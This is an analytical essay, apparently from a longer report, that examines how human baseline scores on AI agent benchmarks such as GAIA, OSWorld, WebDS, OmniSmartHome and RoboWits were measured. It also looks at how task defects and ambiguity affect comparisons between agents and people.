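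## GAIA: a 92 percent score on questions that passed validation

GAIA is a set of questions for AI assistants. To validate each question before release, two people other than its writer answered it, and the benchmark's human score comes from those same answers. The score therefore depends on which questions passed validation, so it is a different kind of evidence from the trials on WebArena and VisualWebArena.

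### Questions with one short answer

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions that usually require browsing the web, reading files or combining facts from several places. One of the easier ones asks how many patients enrolled in a clinical trial on acne, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The person who wrote the question found the answer, 90, in eight steps and eight minutes. A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. Answering it requires identifying the one who appears smaller, looking up the other members of his astronaut group, and working out which of them spent the least time in space and for how many minutes. The answer is "White; 5876".

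The questions fall into three levels, based mainly on how many steps and tools each question's author needed to answer it. The checker compares only the final answer with the reference answer, allowing for small differences in form. The questions don't require changing anything on a website, so the checker can't miss a correct change, as WebArena's sometimes did. Any remaining faults would be in the question's wording, the reference answer or the format the checker expects.

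In 2023, GPT-4 with plugins the researchers chose by hand answered 30.3 percent of the Level 1 questions, 9.7 percent of Level 2 and none of Level 3, or about 15 percent overall. People scored 92 percent. Mialon and colleagues took the human score as a sign that the questions are simple for non-experts, and the gap between the two overall scores became the best-known fact about the benchmark.

### How a question passed validation

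The researchers wrote some questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators, who wrote more. Each question's writer also supplied the answer and listed the steps and tools used. The instructions called for a short, unambiguous answer that would not change with time and did not already appear in plain text on the internet.

Two new annotators then answered each question independently. If both gave the author's answer, the question passed. If either gave a different answer, someone decided whether that annotator had made a mistake. When the question was flawed, the researchers fixed it if they could and removed it otherwise. They estimate that writing and validating one question took two hours of annotators' time.

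The results for the 623 questions that went through this process were:

| Result of validation | Share |
|---|---|
| Both new annotators agreed with the author | 55% |
| One agreed and the other disagreed | 27% |
| Both disagreed with the author | 18% |
| Valid questions, all levels | 68% |
| Valid questions, Level 1 | 75% |
| Valid questions, Level 2 | 68% |
| Valid questions, Level 3 | 47% |
| Human score, all levels | 92% |
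| Human score, Level 1 | 94% |
| Human score, Level 2 | 92% |
| Human score, Level 3 | 87% |

A question counts as valid if both annotators agreed with the author, or if one agreed and the other made a mistake. The 68 percent consists of the 55 percent with full agreement and 13 percent where the researchers attributed the disagreement to human error. This 13 percent is about half of the questions on which only one annotator agreed with the author.

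The remaining 32 percent, about 199 questions, needed repair or removal. Mialon and colleagues write that most disputed questions needed only a simple fix, but most of them seem to have been dropped. About 424 questions were valid as written and the benchmark has 466, so if all 466 came from this batch, only about 42 repaired questions can have been included. Some of the others may have been removed for unrelated reasons, such as a late rule excluding websites that ask bots to stay away.

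### What the 92 percent counts

The human score is the share of correct answers among all the new annotators' attempts on valid questions. Attempts on the other 32 percent don't count, whether they matched the author's answer or not. (The rounded shares in the table give about 90 percent by this definition, so the actual calculation must have differed slightly.)

An invented example shows how this affects the score. An author writes ten questions about a local museum, and two validators answer each one. On six questions, both give the author's answer. On a seventh, one gives the author's answer and the other copies a date from the wrong line. The other three questions are faulty. One asks when the museum opened, which could refer to its founding in 1902 or to its present building in 1931, and the validators choose different years. For the last two, the author misread the catalogue, and neither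 validator gives the author's answer. The author discards all three faulty questions.

| Questions | Number | Answers given | Answers matching the author's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both validators match | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| One validator slips | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Discarded | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The human score is 13 out of 14 (93 percent) without the discarded questions and 14 out of 20 (70 percent) with them.

Seventy percent would be unfair to the validators, since most of the mismatches were the author's fault. The 93 percent figure better measures how often people answer sound questions correctly. But it can't be evidence that the author wrote good questions, because faulty ones are discarded before the score is calculated. If the author had written 30 faulty questions instead of three, the score would still be 13 out of 14.

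By the same calculation for GAIA, the annotators would have matched the question author's answer 68.5 percent of the time if every attempt on all 623 original questions counted. This figure is close to the share of valid questions only by coincidence. The effect of scoring only valid questions is clearest at Level 3, where fewer than half of the questions were valid as written, yet the human score is 87 percent.

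Unnoticed faults don't lower the score either. If the author and both validators misread a source in the same way, the question passes and the validators get credit for two correct answers. The only faulty questions that lower the score are those the researchers kept because they mistook a validator's defensible answer for a slip.

The definition also means that the human score could not have fallen below 50 percent, because every valid question has at least one correct answer out of two. Sound questions that both annotators got wrong are excluded, which raises the score, though probably not by much. If each annotator gets a sound question wrong with probability *e*, independently of the other, the true success rate is 1 − *e*, but the score after these exclusions is 1/(1 + *e*). A score of 92 percent would then correspond to a true rate of 91.3 percent, and the 87.3 percent at Level 3 to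 85.5 percent. The difference would be larger if people tended to get the same hard questions wrong.

The human score also leaves out the repaired questions. By the paper's definition, it covers only questions that were valid as first written, and the paper describes no second round in which new people answered the corrected versions. If about 42 questions were repaired, the 92 percent excludes roughly one in eleven of the questions that agents have to answer.

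### Independent agreement as a test of ambiguity

Mialon and colleagues have a good reply, which is that the validation directly shows the questions are sound, so they don't need the human score for that. Validation is better evidence than a high score on a sample, because GAIA's annotators answered every question that went through it, whereas the WebArena students attempted only a sample of the tasks. Disagreements among GAIA's annotators also led to faulty questions being repaired or removed, while the WebArena students' failures were only counted in a percentage.

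Agreement is especially informative when answers are open-ended. Two people would agree on a yes-or-no question half the time by guessing, but they are very unlikely to arrive separately at 5,876 minutes unless the question points to that answer, the sources are available and the question writer's arithmetic was right. For most questions, one match is therefore evidence that the question is both solvable and coherent.

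In their 2025 checklist, Zhu and colleagues credited GAIA with verifying both its reference answers and its task setup, citing its validation step.

How often two validators catch an ambiguous question depends on how evenly readers divide between its interpretations. If half of readers interpret a question as its author intended, both validators will do so only 25 percent of the time, so the question will usually be flagged. If 90 percent of readers do, both validators will match the author 81 percent of the time, and the question will usually pass. Even when one validator chooses the less common interpretation, the researchers may attribute it to carelessness.

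The validators also had much in common with the question writers. The paper describes both groups as one population, all based in the United States, whose listed academic backgrounds start at a bachelor's degree. They may share assumptions that a reader elsewhere would not. They are also not a sample of the "average human" whose robustness, according to the paper, general AI will have to match.

An agent could also be more literal than any of them. Mialon and colleagues accept that a question may be ambiguous "for a perfectly logical computer" but clear to people. They don't regard this as a fault, because they think AI systems should follow human preferences. This is reasonable for an assistant, because someone who asks an ordinary question wants the ordinary reading. But it means the benchmark also measures how well an agent guesses what the question intends. An agent that fails such a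 question may have found every fact correctly but guessed the wrong intention, and the score doesn't distinguish this from a factual error.

*OWL* (2025) presents a system of several cooperating agents and sorts the system's failures on GAIA by cause. It attributes 9.62 percent of them to ambiguity in the language or the question. The paper's percentages are consistent with a total of 52 failures, so five would be due to ambiguity. The count leaves out ambiguous questions that the agent passed by happening to choose the question writer's reading, so it doesn't give the share of GAIA's questions that are ambiguous.

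### What an audit found in 2026

In July 2026, *GAIA-Verified* provided a more direct check by auditing the 165 questions whose answers are public. It found 27 of them (16.4 percent) defective. It removed 18 that could not be fixed and corrected wrong reference answers for the other nine, leaving a corrected set of 147 questions. It did not rewrite any question or change the checker.

Changes to the web were one of the two main causes. Databases have recomputed their figures, websites have added older records, and pages have disappeared, so some answers that were right in 2023 no longer match what a performer finds. Validation could not have caught this, because the questions were sound when the annotators answered them. Mialon and colleagues expected some questions to break over time. They tied many of them to a date or a version of a page, as in the astronaut question, which specifies "as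 of August 2023", and they suggested replacing broken questions every year. Zhu and colleagues recorded GAIA's environment as static, although they advise in their own checklist against relying on websites that keep changing.

The other main cause was wording that, read literally, leads to a different answer from the question writer's. If both validators understood a question as its writer did, Mialon and colleagues could defend it as clear to people, while an auditor who reads it literally would treat it as defective and remove it. *GAIA-Verified* publishes its evidence for each verdict, so readers can judge these cases for themselves.

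A smaller group of answers was wrong from the start. These are the clearest failures of validation, since three people should have looked at each question. Either a validator agreed with the wrong answer, or a later repair introduced the error.

Finally, two reference answers contain an article, such as "the", although GAIA's instructions to agents forbid articles. The checker doesn't remove articles, so an agent that follows the instructions fails these two questions. Validators were unlikely to notice this. The sample validation form in the paper has the field "my answer matches the correct answer", which suggests that a person compared the answers, and a person would hardly treat a missing "the" as a different answer.

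Validation still helped, because without it the benchmark would have kept the faulty questions among the 32 percent that were not valid as written. Much of the audit's 16.4 percent comes from changes since 2023, so the share that was defective on release must have been smaller, though *GAIA-Verified* gives no count for each cause.

### Agents above 92 percent

The answers to the rest of GAIA's questions are private, and the benchmark's public ranking now uses only those questions. *GAIA Leaderboard* no longer accepts results on questions with public answers because they were "no longer informative". Walker points out in *GAIA (General AI Assistants)* that scores on such questions can be contaminated.

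On 15 July 2026, the highest score on the private questions was 93.36 percent, from a system by the company CustomGPT.ai that combines several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Walker's breakdown by level fits a private set of 301 questions:

| Level | Human score | Top agent's score | Agent's correct answers | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9% | 97.8% | 91 of 93 | 87 |
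| 2 | 91.8% | 91.8% | 146 of 159 | 146 |
| 3 | 87.3% | 89.8% | 44 of 49 | 43 |

The agent is about five questions ahead of the human rate, and four of the five are at the easiest level. This is roughly what we would expect if the human score reflects careless mistakes. The validators took almost seven minutes on average for a Level 1 question and almost 18 for a Level 3 question. A program that copies figures accurately can beat them on the easy questions without being better at the hard ones.

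The 92 percent score is not a human ceiling, because someone had already answered each valid question correctly. For the successor benchmark, Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025) sets the target at 100 percent, which people "should in principle" be able to reach. That target is based on how the tasks were designed rather than on a trial, but it is a more sensible ceiling than 92 percent, which measures how often people avoid mistakes.

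The comparison with people is uneven in other ways. The validators used the web of 2023 and their score covers only valid questions, while the agents used the web of 2026 and have to answer every question, including repaired and outdated ones. Developers, however, can submit improved versions and see how their scores change. CustomGPT.ai submitted one version on 22 May that scored 92.03 percent and another on 3 June that scored 93.36 percent, a difference of four questions. Scores from other evaluations can be much lower. The best agent listed on Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, which also measures how consistently agents perform, answers 79.2 percent of the questions correctly.

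The leading scores are also surprisingly high given what the audit found. If the private questions had the same share of defects as the public ones, about 49 of the 301 would be defective. The top agent missed only 20 questions, so it would have given the expected answer to at least 29 defective ones.

The private questions may have fewer defects, and outsiders can't audit them without the answers. But an agent can sometimes pass a defective question. It may recall an outdated figure from its training data or find it in an archived copy of the page, and it may interpret a badly worded question as its author intended. Repeated submissions could also favour systems that happen to produce the expected answers. The maintainers could investigate by checking which questions all the leading systems miss, since those are the most likely to have a wrong or outdated reference answer.

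## OSWorld: a 72 percent human score that agents passed

On GAIA, the best agent finished about five questions ahead of the human rate. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks released in 2024, the best agent has beaten the human score by almost 18 percentage points. This lead is weaker evidence of agents' ability than it seems, because the people who set the human score were new to the software and nobody appears to have retested humans since the benchmark's builders fixed the tasks.

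### Tasks on a working desktop

*OSWORLD* (2024), by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, presents 369 tasks on a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) running Ubuntu Linux. Most tasks need only one application, such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice spreadsheet program or the image editor GIMP, but 101 need several. Nine computer science students, all co-authors, took more than three months to write the tasks, drawing on help forums, tutorials and video courses.

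A task often begins in the middle of someone's work, such as with a half-finished spreadsheet open. When the person or agent stops, a checker inspects the files, settings or windows on the machine. If the instruction is to delete any cookies that Amazon has saved, the checker reads the browser's cookies and looks for Amazon's domain. The tasks are so varied that they need 134 different checking functions, each of which could contain a mistake. The same paper counts five for WebArena.

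Thirty tasks are infeasible because real users had asked for features that the software had dropped or never had.

### The authors' check and the students' trial

The first of two human checks on the tasks was quality control. Two co-authors who had not worked on a task attempted it, reported unclear instructions, crashes and grading errors to its writers, and helped revise it. The team also fixed faults found during the experiments with people and agents. It spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks.

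The second was the human trial, in which college students of computer science who had never used these programs attempted every task. Because nobody drew a sample, the score has no gap like the 642 WebArena tasks that the graduate students never attempted. The students passed 72.36 percent. Xie and colleagues give a percentage for each category, and the numbers of tasks follow from them:

| Category | Tasks | Passed by students | Human score | GPT-4 |
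|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 18 | 75.00% | 20.83% |
| Office programs | 117 | 84 | 71.79% | 3.58% |
| Browser, email and video player | 78 | 55 | 70.51% | 25.64% |
| VS Code and GIMP | 49 | 36 | 73.47% | 26.53% |
| Several applications | 101 | 74 | 73.27% | 2.97% |
| All | 369 | 267 | 72.36% | 12.24% |

GPT-4 had the best agent score in the paper, 12.24 percent. Its results vary widely between categories, while the students' stay between 70 and 75 percent. Xie and colleagues suggest that people may understand and carry out these tasks quite differently from the models. Because the students' scores are so even, it is unlikely that one badly built group of tasks caused most of their 102 failures. The scores don't show what did cause them, since both beginners' mistakes and faulty checkers could occur in every category.

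The students' median time was 112 seconds, but many tasks took 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that later reviewed the benchmark, thinks the students spent much of this extra time learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. If so, unfamiliarity with the software probably caused many of their failures too.

The co-authors' attempts are better evidence that the tasks can be done, because the co-authors were looking for faults and could discuss each task with its writer. But they had also been writing similar tasks for months. When a student failed a task that two co-authors had completed, the student may have lacked skill, or the co-authors may have known something that the instruction left out.

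### About 300 reported problems

In July 2025, XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, released a repaired version of the benchmark. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent roughly two months on some 300 reports of problems, many from companies that had run their own agents on the tasks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. Fewer than 300 tasks may have been faulty, since several reports can concern the same task. After four rounds of checks, the team had still expected far less trouble, and it concluded that reliable scoring "consumes more human resources than we imagined".

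Some tasks had broken because websites changed. One required exporting results as a file from speedtest.net, a site that measures internet speed, but the site later removed that feature. Other sites began to block automated visitors or show them CAPTCHAs. Like GAIA's outdated questions, these tasks may have been sound when people attempted them. The lab moved some tasks to similar websites and changed some checkers to read a page's address instead of its layout, which changes more often.

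Other tasks had ambiguous instructions from the start. "Fill all blank cells" could mean every empty cell in a spreadsheet or only those in a table. Epoch AI quotes what appears to be a later wording of the same task, which specifies the range B1:E30. A student who filled only the table would probably have passed the original version without noticing the ambiguity.

Checkers also rejected valid alternatives. In one task, the performer has to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which are separated by an empty line. Selecting both paragraphs at once changes the empty line too, but selecting them one at a time does not. The lab decided that the checker should accept both results. Two co-authors could easily have missed the problem by selecting the text the same way as the task's writer.

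Finally, some tasks labelled "infeasible" can be done. The builders marked a task about customising the VS Code background as impossible because the built-in options were insufficient, but an agent can do it by installing an extension. The original checker therefore gave credit for giving up and failed anyone who completed the task, as happened with WebArena's $20 shopping task.

Human trials are particularly unlikely to reveal this last kind of fault. A co-author who searched the VS Code settings and a student who gave up after two minutes would both have confirmed the builders' mistake.

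A few faults appeared only on some machines. One instruction is to copy a screenshot to "where my cursor is located", and a setup script positions the cursor by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor is still loading, the cursor ends up in the wrong place. A person who tests the task on a fast computer will find nothing wrong.

### A human score for a different version

XLANG Lab writes that it mostly repaired checkers, and reworded instructions only when it had to, so that scores would stay comparable. Epoch AI, however, says the same release updated most of the instructions as well as the checkers. The lab published a log of its fixes, so someone could settle the disagreement by counting the changes.

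On either account, the old human score does not apply to the repaired benchmark. But the lab's announcement still uses the figure of about 72 percent "from our original study". It divides the best agent's 60.76 percent on the repaired tasks by the human 72 percent on the original tasks, and reports that the agent has reached 84.4 percent of human capability. If people would score 80 percent on the repaired tasks, the agent would have reached only 76 percent.

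People would probably score higher on the repaired version. A student who lost a point in 2024 for changing the spacing of the empty line would gain it back. Some repairs don't affect the comparison, because they only fix what website changes broke after the students' trial. A few could lower the human score, since someone who gave up on the VS Code background task passed in 2024 but ought to fail now.

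The OSWorld team kept repairing tasks after July 2025, and Epoch AI found that it had changed about another 10 percent of the instructions. Two agents tested six months apart may therefore have attempted somewhat different tasks, and the later one may have scored higher partly because its tasks had fewer faults.

### Epoch AI's task-by-task review

Epoch AI reviewed a version from after the July repairs. The review covered 361 tasks and left out eight that need Google Drive, as most evaluations do. One reviewer examined every task, and a second reviewed a random sample. The published percentages reflect the rates at which both agreed. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10 percent of tasks, or roughly 36, and considers that rate normal for an AI benchmark.

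The errors would have affected a human trial in very different ways. One task requires calculating a price from a table. The reference answer is 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27, so anyone who does the sum correctly fails.

Another task is to find rental cars at Boston's airport "from the 10th to the 11th of next month". The checker also requires pickup and return at noon, which the instruction doesn't mention. If the website defaulted to noon, a person who left the times alone would pass, and the human test would not expose the fault.

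A third task is to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet whose cells are too big. The checker accepts any reduction, so an agent that goes from 260 percent to an unreadable 10 percent passes. A person who zooms out sensibly also passes, so their result doesn't reveal the fault.

The reviewers also found an instruction that refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" they could not identify. Other tasks are worded as requests for advice. In one, the user complains that Chrome always opens funbrain.com and asks "What should I do?" An agent that explains how to change the setting has answered the question but not completed the task.

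### Whether 72 percent limits the number of ambiguous tasks

Epoch AI treats ambiguity separately from serious errors because people often disagree about whether an instruction is clear. It gives no count of ambiguous tasks, but argues that ambiguities affect at most 28 percent of tasks, since people scored 72 percent.

The share of ambiguous tasks could be higher than the students' failure rate of about 28 percent, because people can pass an ambiguous task by guessing what its author meant. In an invented example, suppose that 150 of the 369 tasks are ambiguous and that the students guess correctly on 100 of them. Ambiguity then causes 50 failures. If ordinary mistakes cause another 52, the students get their actual score of 72.36 percent, even though 41 percent of the tasks are ambiguous.

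More generally, let *a* be the share of tasks that are ambiguous and *g* the share of those that students pass. Ambiguity then causes failures on *a*(1 − *g*) of all tasks. This can't exceed the overall failure rate of 27.64 percent, so *a* is at most 27.64 percent divided by 1 − *g*. If students never pass an ambiguous task, the limit is about 28 percent, as Epoch AI says. If they pass half of the ambiguous tasks, it rises to about 55 percent. If they pass 72.36 percent or more, the human score sets no limit on *a*.

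The review suggests that *g* is fairly high. Many tasks seemed ambiguous at first, but the reviewers could often make a reasonable guess, and it often matched the reference answer. One task was to "align" the first text box on slide 3 to the right and those on two later slides to the centre and the left. This could mean moving the boxes or aligning the text inside them. On two of the slides, several boxes also formed a group, so "the first textbox" could mean the whole group or only the top box. One reviewer thought the task fatally ambiguous. The other correctly guessed that it meant the text in the top box. If they had been participants, the first might have failed and the second passed.

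The 28 percent limit holds if a task counts as "affected" only when ambiguity caused the student's failure, but the true share is then probably well below that. Epoch AI notes in a footnote that the original paper did not analyse the failures, and assumes they were a mixture of ambiguous instructions, invalid tasks and people who were not motivated enough for such difficult work. Unfamiliar software must account for some as well.

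The reviewers also noticed that people more familiar with the conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find an instruction too ambiguous to follow. Novices may therefore have failed ambiguous tasks more often than experienced users would. Measuring ambiguity directly would require several people to attempt the same task and someone to compare the results. If they completed it competently but in different ways, the instruction is ambiguous, regardless of how the checker scored the results.

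### Agents above the human score

Agents overtook the students less than two years after the benchmark's release. Simular (2025), an agent developer, announced in December 2025 that its Agent S had scored 72.6 percent, compared with the students' 72.36 percent. That lead is less than a single task adds to the score. According to heise's news report *GPT-5.4*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.7 percent on its release. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 reached 75.0 percent, which OpenAI described as surpassing human performance.

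The OSWorld team runs or verifies results for an official ranking, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces. On 7 August 2026 it included these agents:

| Date | Agent | Score | Could act by running code | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Agent S3 | 72.6% | Yes | Ten, with one selected |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent | 74.5% | Yes | One |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | 80.4% | No | One |
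| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | Yes | One |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Yes | One |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | No | One |

Simular's record depended on making ten attempts at each task and selecting one. A version of the agent that made one attempt per task averaged 66.0 percent over five runs, more than six points below the students.

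Screenshot resolution also determined whether one model scored above or below the students, who could presumably read the screen without difficulty. OpenAI first reported 64.7 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. With a new setting that preserved the screenshots' full resolution, the same model scored 74.0 percent.

By the summer of 2026, such details no longer affected the ranking of agents and students. The top agent missed only about 35 of the 361 tasks, close to the number in which Epoch AI had found serious errors. The agent probably did not fail exactly those tasks, since the team may have repaired some of them by then and an agent can easily pass others, such as the zoom task.

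These results also rule out 72 percent as a human ceiling, and they are better evidence than the students' scores that the tasks can be solved. If an agent can pass 90 percent of the tasks, at most about 10 percent are impossible in their current form, unless the checkers wrongly passed some attempts.

### Why the comparison is loose

An agent that scores 86 percent has passed more tasks on the repaired benchmark than the students, who were beginners, passed on the original. The difference between the versions could account for much of the gap. If half of the students' 102 failures came from faults that the builders have since repaired, the students would have scored 86 percent too. Nobody has tested people on the repaired tasks to find out whether the share was that high.

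The participants' inexperience matters at least as much. An office worker who uses spreadsheets every day would probably beat a student who had never opened LibreOffice, and would be a fairer comparison for an agent meant to do office work. The students' score is a useful measure of what someone can do with a new program and no training, but calling it "human performance" is misleading.

Agents can also avoid much of the clicking. Epoch AI estimates that about 15 percent of the tasks require only typed commands in a terminal, and that in another 30 percent, agents could replace much of the intended clicking with commands and short Python scripts. For example, an agent can fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet with a few lines of code, while a beginner is more likely to look for the right menu or copy the values by hand. Both methods pass because the test checks only the finished spreadsheet.

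The ranking's column on code does not fully separate the two approaches. Epoch AI saw agents without a special tool for running code install Python packages anyway. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, did so to build a table of contact details. The students had a terminal on the same desktop, and as computer scientists some could have written a script, but few people would do that for a two-minute job in a program they had never used.

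The agents' progress is still clear. The best agent's score rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 90 percent in 2026, far more than the repairs could explain. When agents overtook people remains uncertain, because the answer depends on which people and which version of the tasks are used for the comparison.

### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, the OSWorld team released a successor with 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim by following a company guide, finding receipts in emails and bank records, and dealing with a new message that arrives halfway through. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 percent of the new tasks, although it scored 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified.

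The builders again had two people complete every task, and they added checks for faults that a careful person would miss. A second annotator reviewed each proposal before anyone built the task, and a coding agent wrote tests for the checker. Several strong agents then attempted the task, and the builders searched their attempts for solutions the task's writer had not expected.

The team also deliberately searched for false positives and false negatives. An agent could wrongly pass, for example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route but the checker looks only at the places along the way and accepts a driving route. To find false negatives, the team looked for acceptable work that lost points because of harmless formatting differences.

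The paper reports working times for people, and its main results table lists only agents. The times are estimates for a skilled user, recorded by the two annotators who timed each task. They indicate how much work the benchmark contains, but they don't provide a success rate for agents to beat.

A human success rate would also be hard to interpret for tasks this long. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and according to Epoch AI's page on *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent must pass all of them to complete the task. A person with a 99 percent chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, would have about a 76 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 27) of passing all 27. That is only slightly higher than the 72 percent that beginners scored on the original benchmark.

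The fact that a person completed a task doesn't always show that an agent could. One hotel booking task requires closing an advertisement that keeps moving around the screen. A person can follow it with the mouse, but an agent that works from separate screenshots clicks where the advertisement was a few seconds earlier. The paper describes some tasks of this kind as "structurally impossible" for such agents.

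The extra checks may not have caught everything, either. GPT-5.5 labelled attempts by four agents, and people verified the labels. Depending on the agent, 31 to 43 percent of attempts received a label for a plausible mismatch between the state of the task and what the environment or the scoring recorded. The label is broad and includes expired login sessions and missing files, so these percentages are not rates of false negatives. Still, someone should examine the labelled attempts before blaming the agent.

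The team now freezes the versions of the tasks, websites, software and machine images in each official release, and it issues a new release for any correction. Developers should compare scores only within the same release. To keep a human success rate comparable, people would need to attempt at least the altered tasks again after each correction.

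## WebDS, OmniSmartHome and RoboWits: giving people the same tools as agents

The moving advertisement in OSWorld 2.0 can stop an agent but not a person. A human pass is better evidence about agents when people and agents work under the same conditions, and three benchmarks from 2026 partly achieve this. But "the same tools" can mean the same websites, the same instructions or the same robot arms, and people may still see and do things that the agents can't.

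### A 90 percent score on web data science

*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) presents 870 tasks that involve finding data on the web and analysing it. An easy task is to find the lowest price of Apple's shares between 2000 and 2020. A harder one is to calculate from a US health agency's data file how many people fell ill in an average period, then post the result on a forum. The paper's introduction reports that people succeeded on 90 percent of tasks, plus or minus 3, "under identical constraints", while the strongest agent managed 13.2 percent.

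The agent's figure is out of date, since the paper's main results give a higher score of 22.2 percent for BrowserUse, an open-source browsing agent, running GPT-5.1. That reduces the gap from about 77 points to 68. GPT-5.1 is also about a year older than the strongest models of late 2026.

Six people with data-science experience each practised on one task and then received one of two random, non-overlapping sets of tasks, with up to 30 minutes per task. Hsu and colleagues don't report how many tasks the sets contained or what "plus or minus 3" measures. If it is a standard error, it would correspond to about 100 independent attempts, or about 384 if it is a 95 percent confidence interval. It could also be the spread among the six participants or the difference between the two sets, and in either case we could infer almost nothing from it about the number of tasks.

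If the participants were split evenly, three people attempted each set, and their individual results would be more useful than the average. Suppose each person fails a tenth of the tasks. The average score is then 90 percent, whether or not they fail the same ones. If their failures are independent, all three will fail the same task only about once in a thousand tasks, so nearly every task will be passed by at least one person. If all three fail the same tasks, no one passes those tasks, and a tenth of the sample may be broken.

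The sets contained only tasks with reference answers. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a report on enrolment trends for a university's planning committee, have no single right answer, and a language model rates the results from 1 to 5. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the human score confirms the "solvability and realism" of the tasks. The score is good evidence that most of the tasks people attempted are solvable, but it doesn't cover the open-ended ones. It is weak evidence of realism, since people can succeed at artificial tasks too. The eight interviews with journalists, data scientists and other experts that guided the benchmark's design are better evidence of realism.

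### Which agent's tools

Hsu and colleagues report that participants had the same browsing environment, websites and tools as the agents, but the agents did not all have the same tools. Six of the ten systems in the main results used WebArena's basic agent, which can click, type and move between pages. Most of these read each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of its links, buttons and other elements. BrowserUse also received screenshots, and it could load a data file into a table and run Python code on it.

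GPT-4o passed 1.0 percent of the tasks with the basic agent and 12.9 percent with BrowserUse, which has more tools. BrowserUse also kept notes on its progress, so the extra tools may not explain the whole improvement. Participants can't have had the same tools as both agents, and the paper doesn't specify which set they had. Some tasks require fitting a regression or drawing a chart. A participant who completed one of these tasks by running Python would have shown that it is solvable, but an agent that can only click and type might have no practical way to do it.

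Hsu and colleagues also sorted 764 failed attempts by cause. In 40.2 percent, the agents misused information they had already found, and in another 28.8 percent they misinterpreted the request. Navigation errors and failures to notice how a page had responded together made up only 6.5 percent. This suggests that getting to the data was seldom the main obstacle. But the classification has no category for a missing tool or a faulty task, so an agent that misread a long table because it couldn't load the table into a program might count as having misused information.

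### Two people and 400 spoken requests

OmniSmartHome tests whether an agent can work out which household device someone means. A person in a simulated or real room might point and say "Turn that off", or complain about a humming noise. The agent receives a sound recording and an image or video of the room, and operates the devices through a simulator. Grounding accuracy is the share of episodes where the agent identifies the right device. Goal accuracy is the share where it also carries out the request or explains why the request is impossible.

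Jung and colleagues built a separate interface through which the two human participants could inspect the scene and control the devices. Their scores on the 400 sampled episodes, alongside those of the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, were:

| How the speaker identifies the device | Human grounding | Agent grounding | Human goal | Agent goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 97.8% | 95.3% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
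| By pointing | 97.3% | 76.4% | 89.4% | 71.5% |
| By its sound | 93.1% | 97.6% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| By its position relative to the speaker | 93.4% | 87.5% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| By whose room it is in | 91.7% | 72.4% | 80.4% | 57.3% |
| All | 94.8% | 85.6% | 82.3% | 73.4% |

The overall human goal score looks too low. If the sample had the same mix of requests as the full benchmark, the five separate human scores would average about 85 percent. The same calculation reproduces the agent's 73.4 percent exactly. Either the sample had a different mix or one of the human figures is wrong, so the human lead over the agent is between 9 and 12 points.

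When the speaker named the device, people nearly always identified it but completed the request only 82.1 percent of the time, so most failures had another cause. Some requests involve scheduling, and about 29 percent of the benchmark's episodes are deliberately impossible. In those, the performer passes only if a language model judges that it gave the right reason. The controls may also have confused people, because the simulator uses technical settings such as "OccupiedCoolingSetpoint", which a program can handle more easily than a newcomer. Jung and colleagues don't analyse the human failures. The agent's score on these requests was almost the same, so someone should check whether people and the agent failed the same episodes. If they did, those episodes may be faulty.

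People and agents may also have received different audio. The recordings preserve the direction of each sound, but 14 of the 16 tested models couldn't use that information and received a single mixed channel. The paper doesn't specify what the participants heard. If they wore headphones, they could have noticed that a beep came from the left, which Gemini 3.1 Pro could not.

Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than people at identifying devices by sound. An agent can look up which device is running or has an active alarm, so it may not need to hear where the noise comes from. In another test, Jung and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only a transcript of each request, without the image or recording. For sounds made by the only device of its type in the room, grounding accuracy fell only from 78.7 to 76.2 percent. Many of these tasks can evidently be solved without the listening they are meant to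 test, which one could not tell from the high human score.

### Sixty robot tasks, all solved

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a particular reason to check that the tasks in *RoboWits* could be solved, because AI models generated them. The benchmark has 200 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, developed from 30 seed tasks. In one seed task, the robot has to get a cube out of a container too narrow for its gripper. It can pick up the container and pour the cube out. A "pivot" version blocks this solution by fixing the container to the table and provides a long spoon instead. "Trap" versions add a tempting object that doesn't help, such as a spoon too large for the opening, and "add" versions contain clutter.

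Three annotators remotely controlled the robot's arms in the simulator to attempt 60 randomly chosen tasks, 15 of each kind, with two minutes per trial. They could retry after a failure or mark the task unsolvable. They solved all 60, although this doesn't rule out a few unsolvable tasks among the other 140.

Repeated trials test solvability much better than a single attempt would. On average, annotators needed 2.3 trials to solve a seed task, 2.5 for a pivot, 1.9 for a trap and 1.5 for an added-clutter task. If these averages include the successful trial, about 49 percent of all trials succeeded. A conventional human study with one attempt per task might therefore have reported around 50 percent success or lower on the same solvable tasks.

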